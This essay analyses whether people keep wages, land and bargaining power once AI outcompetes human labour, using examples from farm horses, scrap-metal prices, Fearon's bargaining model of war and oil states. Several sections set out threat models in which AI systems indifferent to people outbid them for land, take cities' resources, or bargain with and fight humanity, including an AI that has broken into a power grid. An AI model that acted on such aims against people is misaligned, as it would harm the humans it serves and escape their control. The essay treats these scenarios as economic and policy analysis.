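People could organise themselves so that an AI spends less time supervising them. A thousand weavers with a human manager could sell 20,000 baskets a week under a single contract, which would save an AI 200 hours. The trade would then be worthwhile even if it took the AI several hours to negotiate and inspect. But at one cent an hour, those 200 hours are worth two dollars, to be shared among a thousand people.

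### What happened to the horses?

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but it didn't save most of them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a LessWrong post, describes how in 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used their decline to warn of what technology might do to workers.

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960. Over the same years, the number of tractors grew from very few to more than 4.5 million. A horse could still pull a plough as well as before, but it needed about three acres of cropland for feed each year, whether it worked or not, and someone to look after it. By 1944, mechanisation was saving American farmers about 760 million hours of animal care a year compared with the years around 1920. The land used to grow feed for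 horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

A horse is worth keeping only if its work pays for its feed and care, much as a person without other income can live only if their wages cover basic needs. By the 1950s, many farm horses did too little work to cover their keep. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reported that about two-thirds of the farms still using work animals in 1956 used them for fewer than ten days that year. About 40% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms between 1948 and 1958 were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for cats and dogs.

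So far, people have fared much better than horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that median real wages haven't fallen as Leontief feared. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), economist Maxwell Tabarrok gave several reasons why people differ from horses. He argued that engines beat horses by about the same margin at every task, which left horses little to specialise in, whereas AI is likely to be much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. People can also use new technology, so a farmer with a tractor grows more food, but a horse can't drive one. And people own the AI systems and will spend much of the income from them on things people make.

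People can gain from trade because AI's advantage is larger in some tasks than in others, but that doesn't guarantee good pay. In the basket example, the AI is 1,000 times better at maps and only 200 times better at baskets, and the person still earns 0.005 cents an hour. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and still earn less, if the price of what they make falls faster than their output rises. The tractor made farmers more productive because it needed a driver, but a person adds nothing in the cab of a tractor that drives itself better than they could. Tabarrok expects people to move up to new roles, perhaps as chief executives of companies staffed by AI, but the assumption here is that AI can do that job too.

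His point about ownership is much stronger. Horses were property and had no say in what happened to them, whereas people have money and votes. The analogy fails as long as people keep control of the wealth AI produces. If AI systems control it instead, people end up much closer to the horses' position.

Horses have made a modest comeback. Olmstead and Rhode mention that by 1999 the US had about 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all kept for recreation. People like horses and can afford them. Human work might likewise survive because some people enjoy having a person do it.

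### Paying for the human touch

Some services lose their point when a machine provides them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people watch partly to see other people struggle and win. If machines made everything else almost free, people might spend most of their money on concerts, football and meals served by a human waiter.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how this could work, even if people care only a little about the human touch. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines a person whose wellbeing is

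*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 units of wellbeing and human-made goods at most 1. But there are only so many hours of human work, while machines can go on multiplying. By the time someone has a warehouse full of luxury cars, another concert ticket is worth more than another warehouse.

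Suppose *L* stays at 1, and prices reflect how much one more unit of each good would add to wellbeing. When *K* is 1, about 9% of spending goes to human-made goods. Their share rises to 52% when *K* is 5 and nearly 99% when *K* is 10, so workers would then receive almost all income even though machines could do nearly everything.

Forethought nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero. One reason is that other things besides human work stay scarce, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, and people may pay more for those too. They may also spend without limit on things that help them win, such as armies or lawyers, and some will never run out of uses for money, because they want to fund good causes or live longer.

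Human work also has to compete for people's time. Watching a play performed by humans takes an evening, and the more enjoyable the machine-made alternatives become, the more a viewer gives up by spending the evening that way. Most people wouldn't go back to travelling on slow, bumpy horses even if the rides were free. Human-made films could likewise lose most of their audience if machine-made ones became far better, despite some viewers' fondness for human actors.

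The simple formula also assumes that machines make more and more of the same goods, but companies keep inventing new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today, even though only its maker can sell it, because rivals kept inventing other drinks. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and tents and would spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers compared with cars, phones and other things invented since.

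These comparisons aren't conclusive. Forethought concedes that people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch far stronger programs, and that perhaps no invention will ever replace human footballers. But arts, entertainment and recreation now make up only 1.1% of US GDP, and the sector's wages come to less than 0.6%. Even if that share grew enormously, a few stars might take most of it. A waiter's pay could still rise while labour's share of income fell, and Forethought leaves open whether wages would rise or fall.

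### Who would the customers be?

Smith's $300 haircut depends on customers who can afford to pay $300. He, Tabarrok and Forethought mainly describe economies in which people own the machines and have plenty to spend. Under those conditions, demand for human services could support a lot of jobs, at least for a while.

In the scenario considered here, AI systems hold most of the income and are indifferent to people. They might pay for something only people can provide, such as a record of how people behave, but they have no obvious reason to prefer a human waiter or a human football team. Even if they paid to watch people as a novelty, this would probably employ few of them.

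People could still sell services to one another. For example, a town of 1,000 people might receive $1 million a year from outside, mostly in dividends and state benefits. The residents can spend the same dollar many times on each other's haircuts and concerts, so the town may look busy and prosperous. But unless it borrows or sells property, it can spend only $1 million a year on food, electricity and medicine from companies run by AI. If the outside income stops, the residents can still trade haircuts for concerts, but they will go hungry unless they own land that can feed them or somebody outside has a reason to send them food.

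## When would the land, energy and metal people use be worth more than their work?

The proponent of the multipolar scenario expected the raw materials in people's cities to become worth more than people's labour. This prediction involves more than very low pay. Low pay doesn't give anyone a reason to want a person's land, and someone who has a use for the land may still have no reason to melt down the buildings on it.

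Imagine a hill farmer who grows potatoes on a steep, cloudy slope that nobody else has a use for. If AI could do any job so cheaply that employers would offer her only a few pence a day, her wage would be below subsistence, but she could still eat the potatoes she grows.

A retired bus driver in central London lives on land that would earn far more as a hotel site than he could earn by working. He can stay because he owns his flat. Tenants in the Scottish Highlands didn't own their land, so their landlords could evict them when sheep were more profitable. The hotel company wants the bus driver's land but not the materials in his building, which it would probably have to pay someone to remove.

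A city's metal could also be worth more than its people's labour and still be left in place, if mining ore elsewhere cost less than taking the city apart.

### What a wage has to cover

Whether someone can live on a wage depends on how much land or energy they need compared with the AI that could replace them. Say the AI can do a day of the person's work with an amount *e*(AI) of some resource, while the person needs *e*(H) of the same resource to stay alive for a day. If a unit of the resource costs *p*, no employer will pay more than *p* × *e*(AI) for the day's work. Staying alive costs *p* × *e*(H), so the wage is enough only if

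*p* × *e*(AI) ≥ *p* × *e*(H).

The price of energy is on both sides and cancels out, leaving *e*(AI) ≥ *e*(H). If new power stations halve the price of energy, they halve the cost of the person's food but also the person's pay. Restrepo's wage formula has the same logic, with compute as the resource.

One person's share of the world's cropland could supply far more energy as a solar farm than that person gets from food. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for just over eight billion people, or roughly 2,000 square metres each. If a solar farm produces 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, that plot could supply 20 kilowatts, or 480 kilowatt-hours a day, while the food one person eats in a day contains less than 3 kilowatt-hours.

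An AI that did the person's job on one kilowatt would need only 100 square metres of solar farm. The person's wage would then rent the same area, which is a twentieth of the land that feeds them. To earn the rent on all the land that feeds them, they would have to be competing with an AI that used 20 kilowatts day and night.

That figure depends on how much land a person needs and how much power the land could produce. The table shows how much power the AI would have to use before a person could live on the wage.

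| Cropland per person | At 5 watts per m² | At 10 watts per m² | At 20 watts per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m² | 5 kW | 10 kW | 20 kW |
| 2,000 m² | 10 kW | 20 kW | 40 kW |
| 4,000 m² | 20 kW | 40 kW | 80 kW |

The human body runs on little more than 100 watts, while a server full of AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts today, though it serves many users at once. Even if an AI were much less efficient than a body, it could still outbid people for land. This is mostly because crops turn very little sunlight into food, so feeding a person takes a lot of land.

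People might therefore do better if they stopped relying on farms for food. If factories could make food from electricity and only a tenth of the energy ended up in the food, each person would need about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1.2 kilowatts, which would take 120 square metres of solar farm. An AI that used one kilowatt would still undercut them slightly. Even at perfect efficiency, the food would take about 120 watts, and people also need shelter and heat.

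### Why scarce chips would help

Of course, an AI needs more than land or energy. Someone has to build its chips, and their cost raises the most an employer would pay a person. If the chips for one worker's job cost *h* a day, the condition becomes

*h* + *p* × *e*(AI) ≥ *p* × *e*(H).

If a person needs 2,000 square metres of land, and an AI needs 100 plus chips that cost 50p a day, the person can pay for their land as long as it rents for less than about £960 a hectare a year. Higher rents price them out, because each extra pound per hectare adds twenty times as much to their costs as to the AI's.

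Noah Smith's optimism about jobs depends on chips staying scarce. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he accepted that if companies could make more compute simply by using more energy, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He gave examples of markets that sent resources to distant buyers at the expense of local people. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short, and cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

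In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Steve Newman asked Smith why a "planetary overlord" who cared only about wealth would keep people alive instead of putting everything into chip factories. Smith replied that the overlord might not be able to turn energy into compute quickly enough, depending on the technology. Newman pointed out that companies could keep building older kinds of factories even if each new generation cost more than the last, and Smith agreed.

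Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on more than their essays suggested. Both accepted that many people could become destitute if neither nature nor the law limited the supply of AI and nobody shared out the wealth. Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace every human skill. Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit.

Econlib gives a reason to expect a limit on computing power. The features on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible transistor gate, one carbon atom wide, is about 0.34 nanometres, so density could improve roughly 140-fold. But this only limits how much fits on each chip, and companies could still make more chips. Scarce chips may well protect wages for years because factories are slow to build, but they are not a reliable protection over a century.

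### Barnett's argument about fixed land

The best-known economic case for starvation wages starts from the amount of land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argued that AI would eventually push wages down much as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. He wrote the essay for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. He used a standard formula for total output:

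*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*.

*L* is the number of workers, including AI systems that do people's work, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. But nobody can double the land, so when workers and capital double, output less than doubles and each worker adds less than before.

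With made-up exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousand times as many workers and machines on the same land would produce about 500 times as much, so wages would fall by about half. That is a small fall for such a large increase in workers, and technology twice as good would cancel it.

The price of land is the bigger problem. In a competitive market, the wage in this formula is *aY*/*L* and the rent on a unit of land is *cY*/*W*. Dividing the wage by the rent gives the amount of land that a wage can rent:

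(*a*/*c*) × (*W*/*L*).

*A* cancels out because better technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so it doesn't help a worker rent more land. In the example, rents rise about 500-fold while wages halve, so a day's pay rents about a thousandth as much land as before. Someone whose wage used to cover the rent on enough cropland to feed 500 people could now afford only about half the cropland they need to feed themselves.

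This result depends on the formula's assumption that land and labour always receive fixed shares of income. If AI systems learned to manage with very little land, rents would rise more slowly. People could also avoid this result if they found more land or learned to live on less of it, for example by eating factory-made food.

Barnett mostly discussed what wages would buy in general, and he thought wages could keep rising for many years after companies start to use AI widely. Companies might build AI systems faster than they build railways and factories, which would push wages down, but AI could also speed up invention enough to push them up.

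He didn't think this could last, because technology can't improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would make the economy about 10^129 times as productive, and the observable universe has far fewer atoms than that. Once invention slows, more AI systems would have to share the same land and energy, and wages would fall.

In an economy made up only of people, if wages fall below what workers need to live, some eventually starve, labour becomes scarcer and pay recovers. AI systems don't need food, and companies would keep adding them as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. Wages could therefore settle at the cost of running an AI, even if a person can't live on that.

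Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and about two in three before 2125. He also thinks technology is far from its limits, so reaching them is unlikely to cause a wage collapse by 2045. A more likely cause is AI systems multiplying much faster than the factories, roads and power lines they need. Barnett allowed for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them, and he said he was tentatively optimistic about the near term.

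He expected people to live on investments, welfare or charity rather than starve, though he warned that they might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) went further, arguing that most people would probably become much richer as their wages collapsed. They published this on the blog of their company, Mechanize, which is trying to automate work and so has an interest in the answer. Still, a person with enough other income can pay the rent on their land however little their labour is worth.

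### What a city is worth as scrap

The claim about cities is the easiest to check with real prices. *Metal Stocks in Society*, a 2010 report by the United Nations' International Resource Panel, drew on 54 studies of the metal already in buildings, machines and other goods. Richer countries typically had five to ten times as much of this metal per person as poorer ones. The report estimated that richer countries had 140–300 kg of copper and 350–500 kg of aluminium per person. In several industrial countries, steel has levelled off at about 13 tonnes per person, with about ten tonnes of that in buildings and other construction.

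*non ferrous metal prices 2026* (2026), a monthly guide for the British recycling trade, listed heavy copper scrap at £8,000 a tonne and old rolled aluminium at £1,250 in August 2026. *ferrous scrap metal prices 2026* (2026) listed ordinary old steel at £115–155 a tonne in June. The values below use the middle of each range.

| Metal | Amount per person | Price per tonne | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
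| Steel | 13 tonnes | £135 | £1,755 |
| Copper | 220 kg | £8,000 | £1,760 |
| Aluminium | 425 kg | £1,250 | £531 |
| Total | | | about £4,050 |

Steel makes up about 95% of the weight but less than half the value. With the high end of each estimate and the German steel price from Argus' *Heavy melt prices* (€299 a tonne in February 2026), the total is just under £7,000. The average person in the world has far less metal, worth about £760 at British prices.

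These prices are for scrap delivered to a buyer. Somebody first has to cut it out of walls and pipes, sort it and move it. If that cost £100 a tonne, about £2,700 of the £4,050 would be left. At £300 a tonne, the steel wouldn't be worth taking, and the copper and aluminium would bring in about £2,100.

Some metal would also be lost in recycling. *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* (2022), a study of Germany, cites estimates that recyclers recover 94% of the aluminium in vehicles, 86% in buildings and 64% in machinery. AI could make demolition much cheaper, so £4,050 is reasonable as a generous estimate.

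But a person can sell the metal only once, while wages come in every year, so a fair comparison is between wages and the yearly income from investing the sale money. At 5% interest, £4,050 earns about £200 a year. The metal is therefore worth more than the city's labour if people earn less than that on average, counting children and pensioners. If half of them work, the threshold is about £400 per worker.

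A full-time worker on the British minimum wage earns more than £20,000 a year, so pay would have to fall by about 98% to reach the threshold. The worker would be unable to live on that pay long before then. At today's prices, even £5,000 a year, more than ten times the threshold, wouldn't keep someone fed and housed in a British city.

Interest rates might be much higher in a fast-growing economy. At 30%, the same metal would earn about £1,200 a year, or £2,400 per worker. Metal prices could also rise. If AI companies needed so much wiring that copper cost ten times as much, the metal would be worth almost £20,000 per person and earn about £1,000 a year at 5%. But dismantling every city at once would flood the market and push prices down.

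Still, wages could fall far enough to make the claim true. The basket maker who earned 0.05 cents a day would make about 18 cents a year working every day. Her share of a rich city's metal would earn more than a thousand times as much. If AI labour becomes that cheap, the claim would hold even if scrap sold for much less.

The same calculation makes the metal less of a worry than it first appears. A person who owned their share of it would give up only about £200 a year by leaving it in the walls, which someone with a modest pension could easily afford. People with no other income, or no rights to the metal, would be in danger, but they would probably have lost the land and the food supply already.

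### Would AI need these particular resources?

AI systems could also get more metal from mines. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) reports that getting 1 kg of copper from ore with 1% copper means digging up, crushing and processing 100 kg of rock. Replacing the copper in the table would therefore take 22 tonnes of rock per person. That's a lot of digging, but it wouldn't involve evicting anyone or fighting them in court.

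Cities have some advantages as mines. Recycling aluminium, for example, takes about 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore. But a single steel alloy can contain up to 20 elements, many in tiny amounts that are hard to separate. The supply would also run out quickly. All the copper in use worldwide is about 360 million tonnes at the middle of the panel's range, which equals roughly 16 years of mining at today's pace. An economy that grew rapidly would need new mines even if it took cities apart for their metal.

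Solar panels don't need fertile soil, so AI companies would presumably use deserts before expensive farmland. The Sahara covers about nine million square kilometres. At 10 watts per square metre, it could supply around 90 terawatts, about 25 times the world's present electricity use.

How long that would last depends on how fast the AI systems' electricity use grew. If they began by using as much electricity as the whole world does now and their use grew by 3% a year, the solar panels needed to power them would fill the Sahara in a little over a century. At 30% a year, it would take about 12 years. The panels would then spread to farmland unless the energy came from somewhere else, such as nuclear fusion or space. An economy that could expand into space would lose very little by sparing the Earth, but AI systems that were indifferent to people would still need a reason to spare it.

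More energy would help people who have savings or a pension, because it would make the things they buy cheaper. It would do less for people who live on wages. If chips cost almost nothing, these people's pay would fall as fast as their bills, and they would gain only if the new energy also let them live on less land.

### Data centres and the people next door

Data centres already compete with people for electricity. A 2026 article in Mint cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres would account for 8.5% of US peak power demand in 2027, up from 4.1% in 2025. The article warned that AI firms would bid up the price of land and energy, so people's pay would buy less.

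The forecast is about demand and doesn't show how much AI has raised household bills. Prices may rise only a little if power companies can build enough new capacity, but otherwise households could pay more within a few years, even while most people still have jobs. For now, the electricity mostly serves human customers, so the conflict is largely between different groups of people.

Competition for farmland looks much further away. US peak electricity demand is roughly 750 gigawatts, and 8.5% of that is about 64 gigawatts. At 10 watts per square metre, solar farms producing that much on average would cover 6,400 square kilometres, about 0.4% of US cropland. They could cause bitter local disputes over water, noise and views without noticeably affecting the national food supply.

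Those disputes may matter more than the amount of land involved, because people can still pass laws. Mint described "furious opposition" to new data centres, and some campaigners want to tax them. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a hard cap. Smith, who prefers a milder limit, told Newman that capping data centres' electricity would be simpler than writing separate rules to protect each kind of job.

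He also suggested that governments could take over all natural resources and pay the proceeds to the public, as Alaska does with some of its oil money through the Alaska Permanent Fund. Mint favoured taxes on land and natural resources, which could have a similar effect if governments paid the money out.

A cap keeps land and energy affordable for people, but it also leaves the AI economy smaller. A resource fund would let the AI economy grow and could protect people however high prices rose. Someone who receives the rent on 2,000 square metres of farmland can afford to rent that much land, whether it costs £50 a year or £50,000. They wouldn't need a wage, as long as the AI systems using the land kept paying.

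## What bargaining power would people keep once their work is not needed?

A public resource fund protects people only while somebody makes AI companies pay into it. That depends on how much leverage people still have, and AI would weaken some sources of leverage much sooner than others.

### Where people's leverage comes from

| Source of leverage | What it depends on | How AI weakens it |
|---|---|---|
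| Strikes | Employers can't quickly replace the strikers | AI can take over the work the same day |
| Taxes on wages | The government needs the money | Wages shrink, and AI companies pay the taxes |
| Military and police service | Rulers need many people to obey orders | Drones and surveillance systems do the work |
| Votes | Officials count them and obey the result | AI systems run the offices that carry out the result |
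| Consumer spending | Companies need people's money | People without wages spend less, and companies sell to one another |
| Control of power and chips | People can shut down a site and keep it shut | AI systems run, repair and guard the sites |
| Capacity to do damage | Valuable things are hard to protect | Better security makes attacks fail |

Like strikers, soldiers have leverage only while they are hard to replace. A president who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some may refuse or change sides. Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that states take strikes and threatened coups seriously because their power depends on the support of at least part of the population. A president with an AI army would need far fewer people to cooperate. Laine isn't sure this would make coups easier, since developers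 could also build strict limits into the software on who may give orders.

People's votes should give them power for longer than their work does, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Laine calls democracy the best thing people have in their favour, though he notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. But votes only matter if officials, judges and police are willing to act on them. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, general strikes and soldiers who disobey orders often force him out, and AI would weaken both.

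People might also keep the ability to cut the power to data centres. Threatening to do this would be most useful early on, while people could still manage without AI. Once the water supply and the hospitals depend on the same data centres, switching them off could hurt people more than it hurts the AI systems.

### How much could people demand?

The proponent of the multipolar scenario said people would have "approximately zero leverage". A standard model of war helps make the idea of leverage precise. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. He imagined two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each ($50 minus the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more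 than $30.

The same calculation works for people and AI systems. Let *q* be people's chance of winning a conflict, and let *c*(H) and *c*(A) be its costs to people and to the AI side, as shares of what is at stake. By fighting, people can expect *q* − *c*(H) and the AI side 1 − *q* − *c*(A). Both therefore prefer any settlement that satisfies

*q* − *c*(H) < people's share < *q* + *c*(A).

People could bargain for at most what they could get by threatening a fight. If they had almost no chance of winning and could do almost no damage, they would have almost no leverage.

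| People's chance of winning | Cost to the AI side | Cost to people | Share people could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 30–70% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 5–15% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 0–3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 0–0.2% |

If people had a 1% chance of winning a fight, and the AI side would lose 2% of what is at stake by fighting, people could get at most 3%. Two of those three percentage points come from the damage they could do, so they could get up to 2% even if they were certain to lose. But they might get much less. If people would lose 5% by fighting, they would do better to accept nothing than to fight. AI systems that knew this could make a very small final offer and refuse to negotiate.

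Fearon stresses that the costs are measured relative to what each side could gain. If people could do £2 trillion of damage, that would be 2% of an economy worth £100 trillion but only 0.02% of one worth £10,000 trillion. People's leverage over the whole economy can therefore disappear just because the economy grows, even if they can still do as much damage as before.

However, AI systems might want something much smaller. At the scrap prices used earlier, the metal in all the world's buildings and machines is worth roughly £6 trillion. If taking it by force would cost the AI systems £7 trillion, they would leave it alone. People could therefore keep their homes even if they were far too weak to claim a share of the AI systems' wealth. They would be in more danger if the AI systems wanted the land as well, since it could be worth far more than the metal.

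### Why the two sides might fight anyway

The model predicts a peaceful settlement as long as both sides agree on the odds of winning a fight, can divide what they are arguing about and trust each other to keep the deal. Indifference to people doesn't prevent a settlement. *Freeing Thucydides*, a forum essay on war between AI systems, points out that rational agents would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight even if their goals were incompatible. The exception is an agent that values the other side's losses for their own sake.

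Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that war would be fairly likely, partly because people and AI systems might disagree about who would win. Suppose people think they have a 10% chance of winning, while the AI systems think people have a 1% chance. Suppose also that, whoever wins, fighting would make people lose 5% of the total at stake and the AI systems lose 2%. People then won't accept less than 5% of the total, and the AI systems won't offer more than 3%, so they can't agree on a split.

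Sharing information might not help, because each side can gain by bluffing. Fearon describes how Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence, but they couldn't explain how they planned to win without helping Russia prepare. An AI system that had found a way into a country's power grid would have the same problem, since the operators would fix the weakness as soon as they saw it demonstrated.

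Goldstein thinks such disagreements would be worse between people and AI than they usually are. A score on a test of AI abilities is a poor guide to the chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars between the two sides to learn from. Many people might also assume that AI will always obey, and so see no reason to bargain with it.

Even if people and AI systems agreed on each side's odds of winning a fight, people might not believe that the AI systems would keep a promise once they became stronger. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year for ten years. This year, people have a 40% chance of winning a fight for all of it, and the fight would cost each side 50. If they fight, people can expect 350 and the AI systems 550. Both would be better off if people received 40 a year instead.

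But suppose that from next year people could win at most 3% by threatening a fight. The AI systems would then have no reason to keep giving them 40. Even if the systems gave people all 100 this year, people could count on no more than 27 over the other nine years, or 127 altogether. People would do better to fight now. Fearon notes that in a war like this the declining side may not expect an attack, and fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

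Some compromises, such as Goldstein's example of an off-switch, make this problem worse. AI systems would become weaker as soon as they agreed to have one, and people would become weaker as soon as they agreed to give it up. Each side therefore has to worry that even a small concession will lead the other to demand more.

A slow takeoff makes this kind of war less likely. Powell (2006) found that bargaining can break down when power shifts are large and rapid, and Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often avoid war if power shifts smoothly. If people's share falls from 40% to 39%, fighting over the lost percentage point makes little sense, and the same is true the next year. People could give up nearly everything this way without war ever looking better than one more concession.

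It is also unclear who would fight. A commenter on a forum summary of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that either side would be unified. Goldstein replied that only some AI systems would need to act together, provided they had enough power to compete with human states. People might find it harder to unite, since anyone with a pension invested in AI companies would lose money in a war against AI systems.

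Goldstein applies the model only to AI systems about as powerful as people. He thinks it stops being useful when one side is vastly stronger, because that side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

People might lose leverage over their own governments long before any conflict with AI systems. Educated, healthy workers pay more tax, so governments have a financial reason to run schools and hospitals. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI would remove this reason. A government funded by taxes on AI companies gets no financial return from training a nurse. It might also fall behind rival countries if it spends money on her training instead of on data centres.

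Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. They also worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation governments now need.

Most rich countries are a long way from this. Corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. Governments also spend heavily on some people who do no paid work, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote, and most of them earned their pensions while their work was still needed. It is less clear whether voters could win the same treatment for a whole population that had never worked.

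Oil states provide some evidence, because their governments can also raise money without taxing many workers. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Some political scientists expect rulers of such states to buy political peace with generous welfare, while others expect a small elite to keep the money.

There are examples of both. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources.

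| | Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | In 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 94% |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 59% |

Oman expanded its public services quickly. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept control of the oil money and most people stayed very poor. Comparing two countries can't show how common either outcome is, but it suggests that a government's income from resources doesn't determine how it treats people.

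Comparing many countries is difficult too. Poverty and oil dependence may go together even if oil does no harm, because a country can depend heavily on oil when bad government has ruined the rest of its economy. What happens after a country discovers oil is better evidence than a simple comparison of rich and poor oil producers, although discoveries aren't random either, since companies may prefer to explore in some kinds of country. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after a discovery, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

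Norway fits that finding. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press. It now has a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. Its example suggests that people are more likely to share in AI profits if their country already has strong institutions when the profits arrive than if they hope to build them afterwards.

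Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and even the richest oil state needs people to run its ministries and army. AI profits might never run out, and AI could staff the ministries. The evidence from oil states is entirely about human rulers who want to stay in power. It may help predict what governments would do with AI profits, but it is much less useful for predicting what AI systems that no government controls would do.

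### Could people still make trouble?

A side that can't win can sometimes still inflict enough losses that fighting it isn't worthwhile. Fearon cites Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia. He suggests that a small group may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. In his model, insurgents like these have a low *q* but can impose a high *c*(A).

The threat of revolt can also get people money. Drago and Laine report Eibl and Hertog's finding that credible threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies, Oman in particular, to build welfare states, even though the rulers didn't need their citizens' taxes.

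Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with advanced AI. Surveillance could reveal nearly every plot before it became dangerous, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They also point out that a ruler who made concessions out of fear could take them back once the danger had passed.

The price of security limits how much people can gain by threatening damage. Suppose saboteurs could destroy 2% of what the AI systems own, but guards and cameras that would stop them cost only 0.1% of it. The AI systems would rather pay for the guards and cameras than give people more than that 0.1%. They would probably need most of that protection against one another anyway, so guarding against people too might add almost nothing to the cost.

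For a while, though, AI could make sabotage more effective. An economy that relies on a few huge data centres has more to lose from a broken power line than one that relies on millions of office workers. AI could also help attackers as well as guards, if people still had access to it. People's leverage from sabotage might therefore rise before it falls, and how long it lasted would depend on how quickly security improved.

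### Countries without frontier AI

People in most countries would probably lose leverage earlier than Americans. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), counts 193 countries with no company that develops the most capable AI models. The US government can tax its AI companies, regulate them or even take them over. American voters can push it to share the proceeds, but voters in a country such as Portugal have no such power over an American company's profits.

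The US can also decide who gets to use the models. According to Leicht, when Anthropic announced a limited release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, no firm or government outside the US was on the initial list. By late May, he writes, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. US export controls later effectively cut off the rest of the world from another leading model, Claude Fable 5.

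Some countries have something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes the fast memory that AI systems use. Other countries host American military bases. Leicht suggests that countries with land and electricity to spare could host American-owned data centres in return for access to the AI that runs on them. He thinks the US would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing capacity it had already paid for.

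Leicht warns countries against spending money on second-rate models of their own, since the leading AI powers would have little reason to trade for them. He accepts that no advantage lasts forever. A new way of making chips, for instance, could leave ASML's machines obsolete.

This kind of leverage doesn't depend on ordinary people's work. The Dutch government could block exports of ASML's machines even if AI ran the whole factory, as long as customs officers, or the AI systems that replaced them, followed the government's orders. Whether Dutch citizens benefited would depend on their leverage over their government. If AI systems stopped obeying governments altogether, Americans would have no special advantage either.

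Poor countries with no chip industry and no valuable bases would have little to offer, so their people might have to rely on foreign generosity. Laine calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before donating 1% of it could provide $500,000 for each person on Earth. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 42 years.

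## Could people live on what they own?

A shareholder can collect dividends without working for the company or having any way to threaten it. People own nearly all of the world's wealth today, so if AI makes companies far more profitable, people should receive the profits. AI systems might later acquire property, but people could keep getting richer if total wealth grew faster than their share of it shrank.

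In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi says he thinks people could be "pure rentiers", living entirely on income from property, even if AI systems had no reason to hire them. He argues that AI systems would leave that property alone because seizing it might disrupt capital markets in general.

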